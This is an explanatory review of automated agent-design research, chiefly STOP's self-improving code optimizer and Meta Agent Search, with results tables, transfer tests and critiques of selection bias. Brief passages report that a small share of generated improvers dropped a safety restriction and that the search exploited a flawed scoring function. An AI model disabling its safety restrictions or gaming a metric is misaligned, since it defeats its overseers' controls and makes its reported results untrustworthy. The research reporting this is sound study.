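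A more direct score would measure how well an improver improves improvers, but that definition seems circular. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues avoid the circularity with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the program's score comes from ordinary tasks. If it lands tails, the program first rewrites itself, and the procedure repeats with the new version. With a fair coin, half the weight falls on the program's own results, a quarter on those of its first rewrite, an eighth on those of the second, and so on. This score takes more compute, and the experiments used the simpler meta-utility, so they leave open whether STOP got better at improving itself.

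### Transfer to new tasks

Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better-performing improvers from the parity experiment, the product of four rounds, and tried it on five new tasks without further changes:

- String grid distance: construct a string of As and Bs at a specified distance from a given string.
- Quadratic assignment: place 15 facilities in 15 locations, taking into account the traffic between them and each facility's preferences.
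- 3SAT: find true-or-false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 conditions at once, each of which involves three variables.
- Maxcut: divide a network of 300 points into two groups so that the connections between the groups have as much total weight as possible.
- Parity without noise: the earlier problem with all labels correct.

For each task, the table gives the starting program's score, the average score each of the two improvers reached from it, and the improved improver's lead in percentage points. The largest lead comes first.

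| Task | Starting program | Seed improver | Improved improver | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 |

The improved improver did best on all five tasks. The researchers chose it for its results on noisy parity, so luck on that task can't have inflated its scores on the other four kinds of problem. But it was one of the better improvers, so the table shows what a good run of STOP can produce, and an improver from a typical run might transfer less well.

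The gains vary widely, partly because the tasks have different penalties for failure. In the paper's 3SAT scoring code, a program gets zero for all 100 test formulas if it crashes or exceeds ten milliseconds on any one. The starting program scored 0%, so making it faster and more reliable could have produced much of the gain without a better method of solving the formulas. On quadratic assignment, where the starting program already worked, the score rose by only 1.5 points.

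The Maxcut percentages are also hard to interpret. The first version of Zelikman and colleagues' paper gave raw scores of 587.2 and 742.7, and the later percentages appear to be these scores divided by ten. If so, they don't show how close the programs came to the best possible division of the graph.

A more serious problem is that the two improvers made different numbers of attempts. The improved one sends three batches of requests at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and returns the best program from all three. (It also recalculates the temperatures according to the scores, but never uses the new values.) With six answers per batch, it tries 18 programs, while the seed improver tries six. The table has no result for a seed improver with 18 attempts, or for the greedy loop, so readers can't separate the benefit of a better search from that of more attempts.

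Later research gives reason to take this problem seriously. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites a 2026 comparison in which a group led by Wang gave automatic scaffold search and simpler methods the same budget. The search did not consistently beat using more computation to answer each question, and its gains carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent.

Zelikman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an improver's meta-utility can differ from its average score over all tasks of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is smaller than ε for every improver of up to l characters, where

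ε = √((l × ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here |Σ| is the number of different characters available, and n is the number of practice tasks, drawn independently. For improvers of up to 1,000 characters, with |Σ| = 128 and δ = 5%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 485,000 tasks. The parity experiment used five copies of a single task, so the bound guarantees nothing in practice. The only evidence for transfer is one improver's results on five tasks.

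### The strategies GPT-4 wrote

Most of the strategies that GPT-4 wrote into its improvers were established optimization methods, adapted to a program that calls a language model. The most common was beam search, which keeps several of the best solutions and develops each further. In one version, the program requests ten solutions, keeps the best three, requests five refinements of each at a lower temperature, and returns the best result. This strategy resembles Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold from 2023, although the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021.

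GPT-4 also often proposed genetic algorithms, which combine and alter solutions as EvoPrompt does with prompts. Many of these had little chance of working because they changed random characters in the code, or cut two programs at random points and joined the pieces, which nearly always produces a program that doesn't run. The better versions had the language model combine and alter the programs.

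Simulated annealing, another of the strategies, sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum. GPT-4's version always accepts an improvement, and accepts a solution whose score is lower by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts high and shrinks after each round. When T is 1, the program accepts a drop of 0.1 about 90% of the time, and when T has fallen to 0.1, it accepts the same drop about 37% of the time.

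A less common strategy was to improve a program one function at a time. If a program has five independent parts and the model gets each right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. But five attempts at a single part will include a correct one about 97% of the time. A scaffold that can identify which parts are correct can therefore combine them from failed attempts into a working program.

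Some proposals were useless. One improver ended with a "local search" that swapped round brackets for square ones throughout the program, which either broke the code or made no important difference. STOP's improvers tested such ideas along with the good ones and did not select all of them.

Zelikman and colleagues claim novelty only for the automatic search, in which a program finds methods such as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms and applies them to its own use of a language model. They limit the claim because these methods are much older than GPT-4 and the researchers had no access to the details of its training data.

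### An improver after ten rounds

One of the selected improvers, from a run of ten rounds, combines several of these ideas. It keeps the three best solutions so far and requests more new versions of the better ones. It lowers the temperature as it uses up its budget, so it varies the code widely at first and more cautiously later. To explore, it also doubles the temperature for a random share of requests. This share starts at 10%, and the improver adjusts it according to how many improvements come from exploratory requests and how many from ordinary ones. It stops after three attempts in a row without an improvement.

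GPT-4 added these features over several rounds, starting with the falling temperature, followed by the rule for stopping early and the varying number of requests. It added the exploratory requests in the seventh round and the counter in the eighth. It was unusual for a run to produce a new idea so late. In general, Zelikman and colleagues found that the changes became smaller and less creative over the rounds, even though the model was repeatedly told to propose novel ones. Later rounds mostly extended the existing method, for example by storing scores to avoid computing them twice.

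The printed code has a flaw that undermines its main idea. The program writes its message to GPT-4 once, before the search begins, and includes the original solution in it. It then sends this same message whichever of the three stored solutions it is working on. The stored solutions affect the number of requests and the score that a new version has to beat, but GPT-4 never receives their code and so can't build on them. In effect, the program repeatedly tries to improve the original solution, at different temperatures, and keeps the best results. If its first attempts bring no improvement, it also divides zero by zero and crashes.

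An improver can evidently survive selection with faults like these. The meta-utility measures only the programs that an improver returns, so a feature that does nothing does not lower the improver's score. A description of an improver's strategy, even one based on the comments in its code, is therefore weak evidence of why it scores well.

### Weaker models

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment 25 times with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. Only three runs gained at least 3%, and the average score fell over the rounds, even though the seed improver started higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%). GPT-4 started lower mainly because it more often wrote elaborate programs that ran out of time, including one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes through the data.

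GPT-3.5 proposed generally reasonable ideas, including genetic algorithms and local search, but its code was often wrong or too simple. It failed in two ways that the researchers did not observe with GPT-4.

In one case, the new improver did little harm to parity programs but damaged improvers. For example, an improver might replace text at random in a small share of a program's lines. If each line has a 2% chance of damage, a ten-line program stays intact 82% of the time, but a 50-line program only 36% of the time. Such an improver can get a respectable meta-utility on the short parity programs and then ruin its own longer code in the next round.

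The other failure begins when most of the new improvers make programs worse. The highest score may then go to an improver that mistakenly returns the original program unchanged. Once STOP adopts it, the search is stuck, because the improver returns its own code unchanged in every later round.

Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, also got worse over the rounds, but more gradually. It was poor at improving parity programs. Its changes to the improver were small and mostly harmless, such as rewording the prompt, adding documentation or storing scores for reuse.

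Self-modification of this kind thus seems to need a model that can write correct code for a fairly abstract purpose. With less capable models, further rounds add errors faster than improvements. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for models that edit their own weights. In one model family, the smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and only the largest improved.

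Zelikman and colleagues concluded from their GPT-3.5 results that STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model then available. Open models have since improved a great deal. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search that used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to evolve a coding scaffold. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the finished scaffold solved 96.89% of the 225 programming tasks in the Polyglot benchmark. An unknown part of that score is due to the stronger model, but the result shows that an open model can now carry out such a search.

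### What limited STOP

STOP needs a utility function that takes little compute to run and is easy to describe to the model, which many tasks lack. Parity programs suit STOP because a computer can score each one in seconds. A single round may require thousands of scorings, so STOP would be impractical if each took an hour, as it might for a large software project.

The utility function also has to be free of mistakes, since the search will exploit them. An early version of the parity score had a flaw that let some generated code get an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. In a separate test of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, under 1% of the improvers each model generated dropped a safety restriction.

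Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts build by hand. They compared STOP with two simple baselines on the parity task, but not with any expert-built scaffold. They also left a closer study of other seed improvers to future work, so it is unclear how much the results depend on their 20-line seed.

Finally, STOP keeps only one improver at a time. If a round produces a worse version, the next round starts from it, and the search can't return to the better one. The researchers point out that an improver can keep a population of solutions during its own run, and the one from the ten-round run does. But that population disappears when the run ends, and the next round receives a single program.

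## A fixed designer that writes new agents in code: Meta Agent Search

In STOP, the same program was both the designer and the design, so one bad rewrite could harm every later round. Meta Agent Search separates the two roles. Its designer, the meta agent, is a program that prompts a language model to write new agents. The search never changes this program, so it can't get better or worse at designing. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced the method and a general way of describing such searches.

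### Agent design as a search problem

Hu and colleagues use the name Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) for methods that automatically invent the parts of an agent or combine them in new ways. They describe each method by three components, as researchers do for the automated design of neural networks:

- The search space contains every agent that the method can represent.
- The search algorithm determines which of those agents the method tries.
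- The evaluation function scores an agent. It is a utility function whose candidates are agents.

In Promptbreeder, for example, the search space is pairs of task-prompts, the search algorithm is the tournament, and the evaluation function is accuracy on training questions.

Hu and colleagues scored only the quality of the answers, so calling the model dozens of times doesn't lower a candidate's score. An evaluation function could also include cost, speed or safety.

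The name has caught on. A survey preprint with the same main title, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2026), uses the name for work from 2022 onwards, including the search for better prompts.

### The case for searching in code

Hu and colleagues chose Python code as their search space. Their main argument is that Python is Turing complete, which means that it can express any computation a computer can carry out. A search over Python programs can therefore reach, in theory, any combination of prompts, tools and sequences of calls. Promptbreeder could not produce a scaffold that checks its work only when two attempts disagree. In Python, this takes one `if` statement:

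```
def forward(question):
    first = solve(question)
    second = solve(question)
    if first == second:
        return first
    return check(question, first, second)
```

Here `solve` and `check` stand for functions that send the model a prompt and return its answer.

The other arguments for using code are practical. People can read code, so they can see how an agent works and look for faults. Code can also build on existing software, such as open-source libraries for agents. Finally, language models are good at programming, and a search over specially designed graphs or networks would make little use of that skill.

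Turing completeness determines only which programs a search could express. Obscure languages that models write badly are also Turing complete, and the property doesn't indicate how many programs a search must try before it finds a good one. A program also can't use a resource, such as a search engine, unless someone gives it access. The models' programming skill matters more for what a search will find. Meta Agent Search tries only 25 or 30 programs, and that skill makes them more likely to run and do something sensible.

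In *AFlow*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) agree that code is the most complete way to represent an agent, but argue that Meta Agent Search searches the space of possible code too inefficiently to find good agents in a limited number of iterations. Their competing system searches a smaller space. It fixes the model, temperature and output format, and supplies ready-made building blocks for common steps such as reviewing an answer or combining several answers.

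*ADIAS* (2026) describes the same trade-off. A restricted search space can exclude a component that the task needs, but useful designs may be extremely rare in unrestricted code. The paper's method lets the designer write any code but gives it hints about which mechanisms are likely to suit the task.

### How the meta agent designs an agent

Hu and colleagues supply a framework of under 100 lines that sends prompts to a model and organises the replies, so the designer model only has to write a single function for each new agent. The function, called "forward", receives a question and returns an answer.

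The search stores every agent's code and score in an archive. The archive starts with hand-designed agents, including chain-of-thought, the vote and Self-Refine. In Self-Refine, the model answers, a second call criticises the answer, and the model tries again until the critic accepts its answer or it has made five revisions.

In each iteration, the meta agent sends the model a prompt with the framework's code, the whole archive, a task description and examples of common coding mistakes. The prompt also includes a request for an "interestingly new" agent and encouragement to borrow ideas from academic papers, including those in other fields. The model first describes its idea and how to implement it, then names the agent and writes its forward function.

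The model then reflects on its proposal in two rounds. In the first, it compares the proposal with the archive, looks for mistakes, and revises the proposal or replaces it if it isn't new enough. In the second, it checks the code again against the list of common mistakes.

The program then runs the agent on the validation set. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and repairs the code, up to five times. The released code allows three repairs by default, according to *MetaAgent-X* (2026). Finally, the program adds the agent and its score to the archive and begins the next iteration. As a precaution, Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand.

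Meta Agent Search keeps all the earlier designs, good and bad, whereas Promptbreeder's tournament removes weak candidates. The model receives all of these designs and chooses which ones to build on. For each, it gets only the code, description and score, not which questions the agent got wrong or why. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a lot of useful information. GEPA later supplied this kind of information for improving prompts.

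The scores are also about as rough as Promptbreeder's, since the validation set had only 128 questions in most of the experiments.

### The best agent for ARC

Hu and colleagues examined one search in detail, which used the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC. As in all their searches, GPT-4o designed the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. They used 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing, all from the easier public set and with grids no larger than five by five. They ran each agent on every puzzle five times.

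An agent had to write a program that turns the input grid into the output grid. The framework provided one function to test the program on the puzzle's example grids and another to run it on the test grid.

The search ran for 25 iterations. In the third, the model designed an agent that writes several solutions, refines them and combines the best, and many later designs used this pattern. Three more ideas followed:

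- Iteration 5 introduced feedback of several different kinds.
- Iteration 11 introduced "experts" that assess particular qualities of a solution, such as efficiency and simplicity.
- Iteration 12 introduced feedback that imitates a human reviewer.

None of these ideas brought a high score at first, but all three appear in the best agent of the run, the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". It works as follows:

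1. The model writes five programs, and the agent drops any that fail on every example grid.
2. For each remaining program, the model writes one piece of human-like feedback and three expert reviews, on efficiency, readability and simplicity.
3. The agent merges the feedback, and the model uses it to revise the program three times.
4. The agent picks the three programs that solve the most examples, and the model writes a final program based on them.

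Hu and colleagues present this as evidence that the search progresses by combining earlier discoveries. But the agent's code, printed in an appendix, contains mistakes that largely disable the feedback.

The framework lets an agent give each model call a role, which becomes part of the prompt ("You are a..."). This agent's code passes the three expert titles as names instead of roles. All three calls therefore keep the default role, "helpful assistant", and the model apparently receives the same request three times. The code then stores each reply under its role, so each one overwrites the one before and only the last is kept.

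The merging step does more damage. It splits all the feedback into single words, removes duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. When the model revises a program, it receives these scrambled words instead of the original feedback, which includes the report on which example grids the program got wrong.

The ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12 therefore can't have contributed much to this agent's score. Its working parts are the multiple attempts, the tests on example grids, the revisions and the final choice, which together are close to the design from iteration 3.

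Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found similar faults in the output of automatic design methods, a group in which they include Meta Agent Search. The roles within an agent were often redundant, and many of the elaborate designs effectively just sampled several answers and took a vote.

The account of ideas building on one another also comes from a single run, and no comparison run hid earlier designs from the model. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) later made that comparison in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* and found that the search did better with earlier designs hidden.

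On the test puzzles, the best agent from the search scored 13.7%, or about eight of the 60 puzzles. The vote, the best of the five hand-designed agents, scored 8.0%, or about five puzzles. The search's agent can make up to 41 model calls per puzzle: five for the first programs, up to seven for each program it keeps, and one for the final version. The vote needs five or six calls, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

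### Results on four question-answering benchmarks

Hu and colleagues ran a separate 30-iteration search on each of DROP, MGSM, MMLU and GPQA. Each test set had 800 questions, except GPQA's, which had 166 questions that they ran each agent on five times. For comparison, they tested seven hand-designed agents and the prompts found by OPRO. They also repeated the search starting from an empty archive. DROP scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy in per cent.

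| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search | Search from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (maths) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The best hand-designed agent differs from row to row. On MGSM, for example, it is a debate in which several copies of the model with different roles discuss the answer for two rounds.

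Meta Agent Search led the hand-designed agents by 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM, far more than chance would explain. On MMLU and GPQA it led by only 3.7 and 3.0 points. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so those leads could be due to chance. Its leads over OPRO on these two benchmarks were even smaller.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the size of the gain depends on why the model fails. On DROP and MGSM, GPT-3.5 probably knows enough to answer but miscalculates or invents details, and a better scaffold can catch these errors. On MMLU and GPQA, it often lacks the necessary knowledge, which rearranging calls to the same model cannot supply. They did not test this hypothesis by sorting the errors into types.

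Weak baselines may also have enlarged the maths gains. In these experiments, GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought solved only 34.9% of GSM8K problems, whereas the older PaLM had reached 56.9% with worked examples. One possible cause is that the framework makes the model give its working and answer in a strict data format. If that format lowered the simple agents' scores, part of the maths improvement may come from overcoming a problem the framework created.

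The search that started from an empty archive did slightly worse on three benchmarks than the search that started with hand-designed agents, but it scored 67.5% on MGSM, 14.1 points higher. Hu and colleagues suspect that the hand-designed agents narrowed the range of ideas the model tried.

Chance is another explanation. The reported margins of error cover only the luck involved in answering a particular set of questions. They don't cover variation between searches, and two searches from the same starting point might produce very different results.

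The version of GPT-4o that designed the agents seems to have been better at MGSM and DROP than any of the agents it wrote for GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's published *simple evals* results, it scored 89.9% on MGSM and 83.7 on DROP with a simple prompt and no elaborate scaffold. The comparison is loose because the prompts and question sets differ.

### Transfer to other subjects

Hu and colleagues' tables only partly support their claim that they "consistently observe" the agents remaining superior in new subjects and with new models. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, repeats the claim and calls the transfer robust.

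To test transfer between subjects, Hu and colleagues ran the top three agents from the MGSM search on seven other benchmarks without further changes. The benchmarks included GSM-Hard, SVAMP and ASDiv, which are sets of maths problems.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Top maths agent | Second maths agent | Third maths agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.6 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 27.6 |
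| SVAMP | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| ASDiv | 89.2 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| DROP | 65.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 29.9 |

The largest gain, on GSM8K, is the least surprising, because GSM8K has the same kind of problems as MGSM in a different language. The gains are only a few points on SVAMP and ASDiv, where the simple agents already did well.

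The DROP result is better evidence of a general skill, because agents designed for maths problems beat every hand-designed agent at reading comprehension by at least 4.6 points. They still scored well below the 79.4 that the search reached when run on DROP itself.

The maths agents lose this advantage on MMLU and GPQA. The top maths agent scored 62.4% on MMLU, lower than plain chain-of-thought (65.4%) and all six other hand-designed agents. Only one of the three maths agents beat the best hand-designed agent on MMLU, by 1.1 points. On GPQA, all three scored below the best hand-designed agent. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so the maths agents may be no worse than the hand-designed ones on these benchmarks, but they are not consistently better.

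### Transfer to other models

For the other transfer test, Hu and colleagues took the three best agents from the ARC search, all developed with GPT-3.5, and ran them on ARC with three other models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote (hand-designed) | 8.0 | 5.3 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
| Self-Refine (hand-designed) | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
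| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

With GPT-4o, all three agents beat Self-Refine by 7 to 14 points. With the two Claude models, the agent that was best with GPT-3.5 scored slightly below Self-Refine. The Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent, third with GPT-3.5, did best with every other model and beat Self-Refine by nine points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents can therefore transfer well to other models, but an agent's rank with one model was a poor predictor of its rank with another.

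Hu and colleagues infer from this reversal that GPT-3.5 is worse at judging and refining answers and so needs more elaborate feedback. The agent that won with GPT-3.5 has a complicated feedback mechanism, while the one that won elsewhere has simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. The printed code makes their inference hard to accept, because the elaborate feedback reached GPT-3.5 only as a jumble of words.

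### Choosing agents by their test scores

The search used only validation scores. But Hu and colleagues also ran every ARC agent on the test puzzles and picked the three agents for the transfer experiment by test accuracy. Selecting agents this way turns the test set into a second validation set, so the selected agents' test scores tend to be too high.

As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that all 25 agents from the ARC search had the same true accuracy as the vote, 8%. Each made 300 attempts, five on each of 60 puzzles, so the luckiest would typically score about 11%. Chance could thus account for around three of the 5.7 points by which the best agent led the vote. The best agent's 13.7% is still higher than luck alone would usually produce, so some of the gain is probably real.

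Switching to another model removes part of this bias, because GPT-3.5's lucky guesses don't carry over. But the transfer experiment apparently used the same 60 puzzles. An agent that happened to suit those puzzles would keep its advantage with every model, and might lose it on new puzzles.

When *MetaAgent-X* had to repeat the search on a new benchmark, it avoided the problem by choosing the agent by its validation score. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which evaluates how well coding agents can build other agents, keeps the test questions hidden throughout development.

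Rerunning the chosen agent can also show that its original score was lucky. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026), an adapted form of Meta Agent Search found an agent that scored 0.360 during the search but averaged 0.337 when the researchers ran it again. A drop that small could be chance, but it is in the direction expected if the first score was lucky.

### The parts that never change

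Meta Agent Search can rewrite more of an agent than Promptbreeder can, but it cannot change the meta agent that designs the agents. The meta agent's prompts, its two rounds of reflection, the limit on repairs and the scoring stay the same throughout the search. In Yin and colleagues' terms, it updates the policy with a fixed learning rule.

As the archive grows, the model can draw on earlier designs when it writes new ones, which Hu and colleagues describe as a way of "learning to learn". But the instructions for using the archive stay the same. Hu and colleagues point out that a similar search could improve the meta agent, since it is itself an agent, but they left this for future work.

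The Meta Agent Search experiments also tested only tasks in which an agent receives one question and returns one answer. An agent that repairs software or controls a robot has to act, look at the result and decide what to do next, so an early mistake can undermine every later step. Each trial also takes longer, which limits how many designs a search can test. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* applied the method to tasks in which an agent acts in an environment. On one task, the search ran for 20 iterations without finding an agent better than the one it started with.

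## Whether the archive helps and whether the search pays for itself

The archive in Meta Agent Search makes the prompt longer and more expensive each round. In October 2025, El and colleagues tested whether the growing archive leads to better agents and whether the finished agent is worth the cost of finding it.

### Three ways of using the archive

They ran three versions of the search, which differ only in the designs that the model receives:

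- All designs: the seven hand-designed agents that start the archive, called seeds here, and every agent designed since. This is the original method.
- Seeds only: the same seven seeds in every round. The model never receives its own earlier designs, so the 30 rounds are 30 separate attempts at one request.
- Best seven: the seven highest scorers so far, whether seeds or new designs.

After each search, they picked the agent with the highest validation score and ran it on the test set. They also chose the best seed by validation score. The table gives average test scores over three runs.

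| Benchmark | Best seed | All designs | Seeds only | Best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The search scored 3.7 points higher on average when the model never received its own earlier designs. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from MGSM, where scores also varied widely between runs, and the gaps on the other benchmarks are under two points. Three runs are too few to show that the full archive does harm, but they give no sign that it helps. When the model was given only the seed designs, the search beat the best seed by 6.9 points just by making 30 attempts and keeping the best.

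With the full archive, the model also seems to have written more broken agents. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the 15 best agents from each full-archive search averaged 20.7%, compared with 29.1% for seeds-only searches. In at least some runs, many agents must have crashed or returned unusable answers, though El and colleagues did not establish why.

They conclude that the best-seven version improves on the other two, but this holds only for validation scores. Its winners averaged 60.3 on the validation set, against 60.0 for seeds only, and its 15 best agents averaged 53.1 against 51.2. On the test set, the seeds-only winners did better, averaging 55.9 against 55.2. Neither gap between the winners is large enough to rank the two versions. The best-seven version uses validation scores both to choose which designs the model receives and to pick the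 winner, so it has more opportunity to fit the validation questions.

These results apply to archives given to the model to read. An archive can also supply the next agent to modify, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which did worse without its archive.

### Lower scores than in the original paper

When El and colleagues reran the original method, it scored lower on all four benchmarks than Hu and colleagues had reported, by 3.4 points on MMLU and up to 12.2 on MGSM. El and colleagues used nearly the same settings, keeping the original models (GPT-4o as designer, GPT-3.5 to run the agents), the 30 rounds and the 128 validation questions (for GPQA, 32 questions run five times each).

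The settings differ mainly in test set size. El and colleagues used 200 questions and Hu and colleagues used 800, except on GPQA, where they used 160 and 166 respectively. A smaller test set makes scores less precise but doesn't lower them on average. The best seeds scored within about three points of the original figures, so the questions were probably about equally hard.

Variation between searches is a more likely cause. El and colleagues averaged three searches, while the original table lists one agent per benchmark. Hu and colleagues' scores would also be somewhat too high if they picked these agents by test accuracy, as they did on ARC.

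### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a search produces 30 agents, all with a true accuracy of 30%, and scores each on 128 questions. The standard deviation of each score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 128) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent scores lies, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score around 38%, and appear about 8 points better than it is.

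A separate test set corrects this error, since the winner will score 30% on it on average. In El and colleagues' experiment, the best-seven winners on MMLU fell from 76.6% on the validation set to 65.8% on the test set. Selection may not explain the whole drop, since the validation questions could also have been easier. On DROP, the best-seven winners fell by only 1.2 points.

The test set can't correct the search's choice of agent. If one of the 30 agents had a true accuracy of 33% and the rest 30%, the search would pick the better agent only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, testing the chosen agent would show that it is mediocre but wouldn't identify the better one.

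A test score also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 points for 200 questions in this example, and it measures only one agent from one search.

### Agents that solve the same questions

A search produces dozens of agents but normally uses only one. If different agents were good at different questions, a program could send each question to the agent most likely to solve it. El and colleagues therefore measured how often the agents solved the same questions.

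They used cosine similarity. When each answer is either right or wrong, this is the number of questions both agents solve, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each solves. Two agents that each solve 60 of 100 questions would share about 36 if their successes were unrelated, for a similarity of 36/60 = 0.6. If they shared 54, the similarity would be 0.9.

The designed agents tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. The overlap was generally greatest in the best-seven version, where new agents descend from a few high scorers, and lowest with the full archive. But the measure makes accurate agents look alike, because any two agents that each solve 90% of the questions must solve mostly the same ones. The full archive's overlap may therefore be lower partly because its agents are weaker. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias and found similar trends with a second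 measure that also counts shared failures.

They also pooled all 90 agents from the three runs of each version and counted the questions that at least one agent solved. On GPQA, the share was between 91.9% and 94.4%. If 90 agents guessed independently among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right on every question. The high share therefore doesn't show that the agents complement one another well, and the 6 to 8% of questions that all 90 missed are a sign of shared weaknesses. Getting the remaining questions right would still require a way to choose which agent to trust on each one.

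This overlap also reduces the selection bias, because agents that do well on the same questions share more of their luck. If the correlation between the scores in the earlier example were 0.5, the winner's score would be about 6 points too high instead of 8.

### Meta Agent Search as a baseline for rival methods

Two groups with competing methods also ran Meta Agent Search, and both reported poor results. In *AFlow*, Zhang and colleagues blame the way Meta Agent Search uses its archive. They argue that a growing list of designs loses information as the prompt gets longer, so it gives the model little guidance on how to raise the score.

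AFlow arranges its earlier designs in a tree, with each new design attached to the one it modifies. A round has four steps:

1. The program picks an earlier design from the top scorers and the blank starting template. It shares a fifth of the probability equally among them and assigns the rest by score.
2. The model receives this design, a record of the changes that earlier rounds made to it and whether each one helped, and logs that compare its answers with the correct ones.
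3. The model makes one change, such as adding a review step or rewording a prompt.
4. The program runs the new design five times on the validation set and adds the result to the record.

The model therefore receives the detailed history of one design instead of a summary of all the designs. El and colleagues' results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' criticism of the full list, but El and colleagues did not test AFlow's remedy.

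Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks in reading, maths and programming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed the agents, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ran them. AFlow averaged 80.3 and Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2, even though it had 30 rounds to AFlow's 20. Meta Agent Search also scored lower than a single direct call to GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 72.8, and a vote among five answers, which averaged 76.0. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, Meta Agent Search scored 53.4 and the direct call scored 71.8.

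Those scores are suspiciously low. The original method's archive starts with the vote, so if the search found nothing better, a user who compared the winner with the seeds on the validation set would probably have kept the vote and scored about the same, not nine points lower. The agents may have contained faults, or the adapted method may have suited these tasks badly. AFlow's 4.3-point lead over the vote is therefore a better measure of its value than its 13.1-point lead over Meta Agent Search.

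The second comparison uses tasks that take many steps. *AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. It takes modules from 16 published agents, which give 1,050 possible combinations. Its search tries new combinations and also has a model write new modules. To save money, it uses another model to predict how well a new combination will do, and skips those predicted to do poorly.

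The table gives their results with GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 100. The scoring rules differ between tasks. "Random modules" is a search that combines existing modules at random.

| Task | Chain-of-thought | Meta Agent Search | Random modules | AgentSquare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 48.5 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 60.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 40.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 69.5 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 69.7 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
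| M3ToolEval (using tools) | 44.8 | 47.5 | 43.8 | 52.4 |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 48.7 | 37.3 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| PDDL (strategy games) | 54.2 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 66.9 |

Here Meta Agent Search beat chain-of-thought on five of the six tasks, but random combination beat Meta Agent Search on four. With GPT-3.5, random combination beat it on all six. Random combination had the advantage of using modules that people had already designed for this kind of agent. Shang and colleagues gave the search methods the same budget of tokens (the units of text that models process), but they acknowledge that Meta Agent Search may need more rounds because it searches all possible code.

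Both groups had a method of their own to promote and had to adapt Meta Agent Search to new tasks. Later papers show how much such adaptations vary:

- *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 both to design the agents for Meta Agent Search and to run them. It also reports that AFlow's instructions to the designer did not carry over to other models, and calls its own comparison with AFlow "not completely fair".
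- *MetaAgent-X* had Meta Agent Search propose four agents per round on new benchmarks, where the original proposes one.
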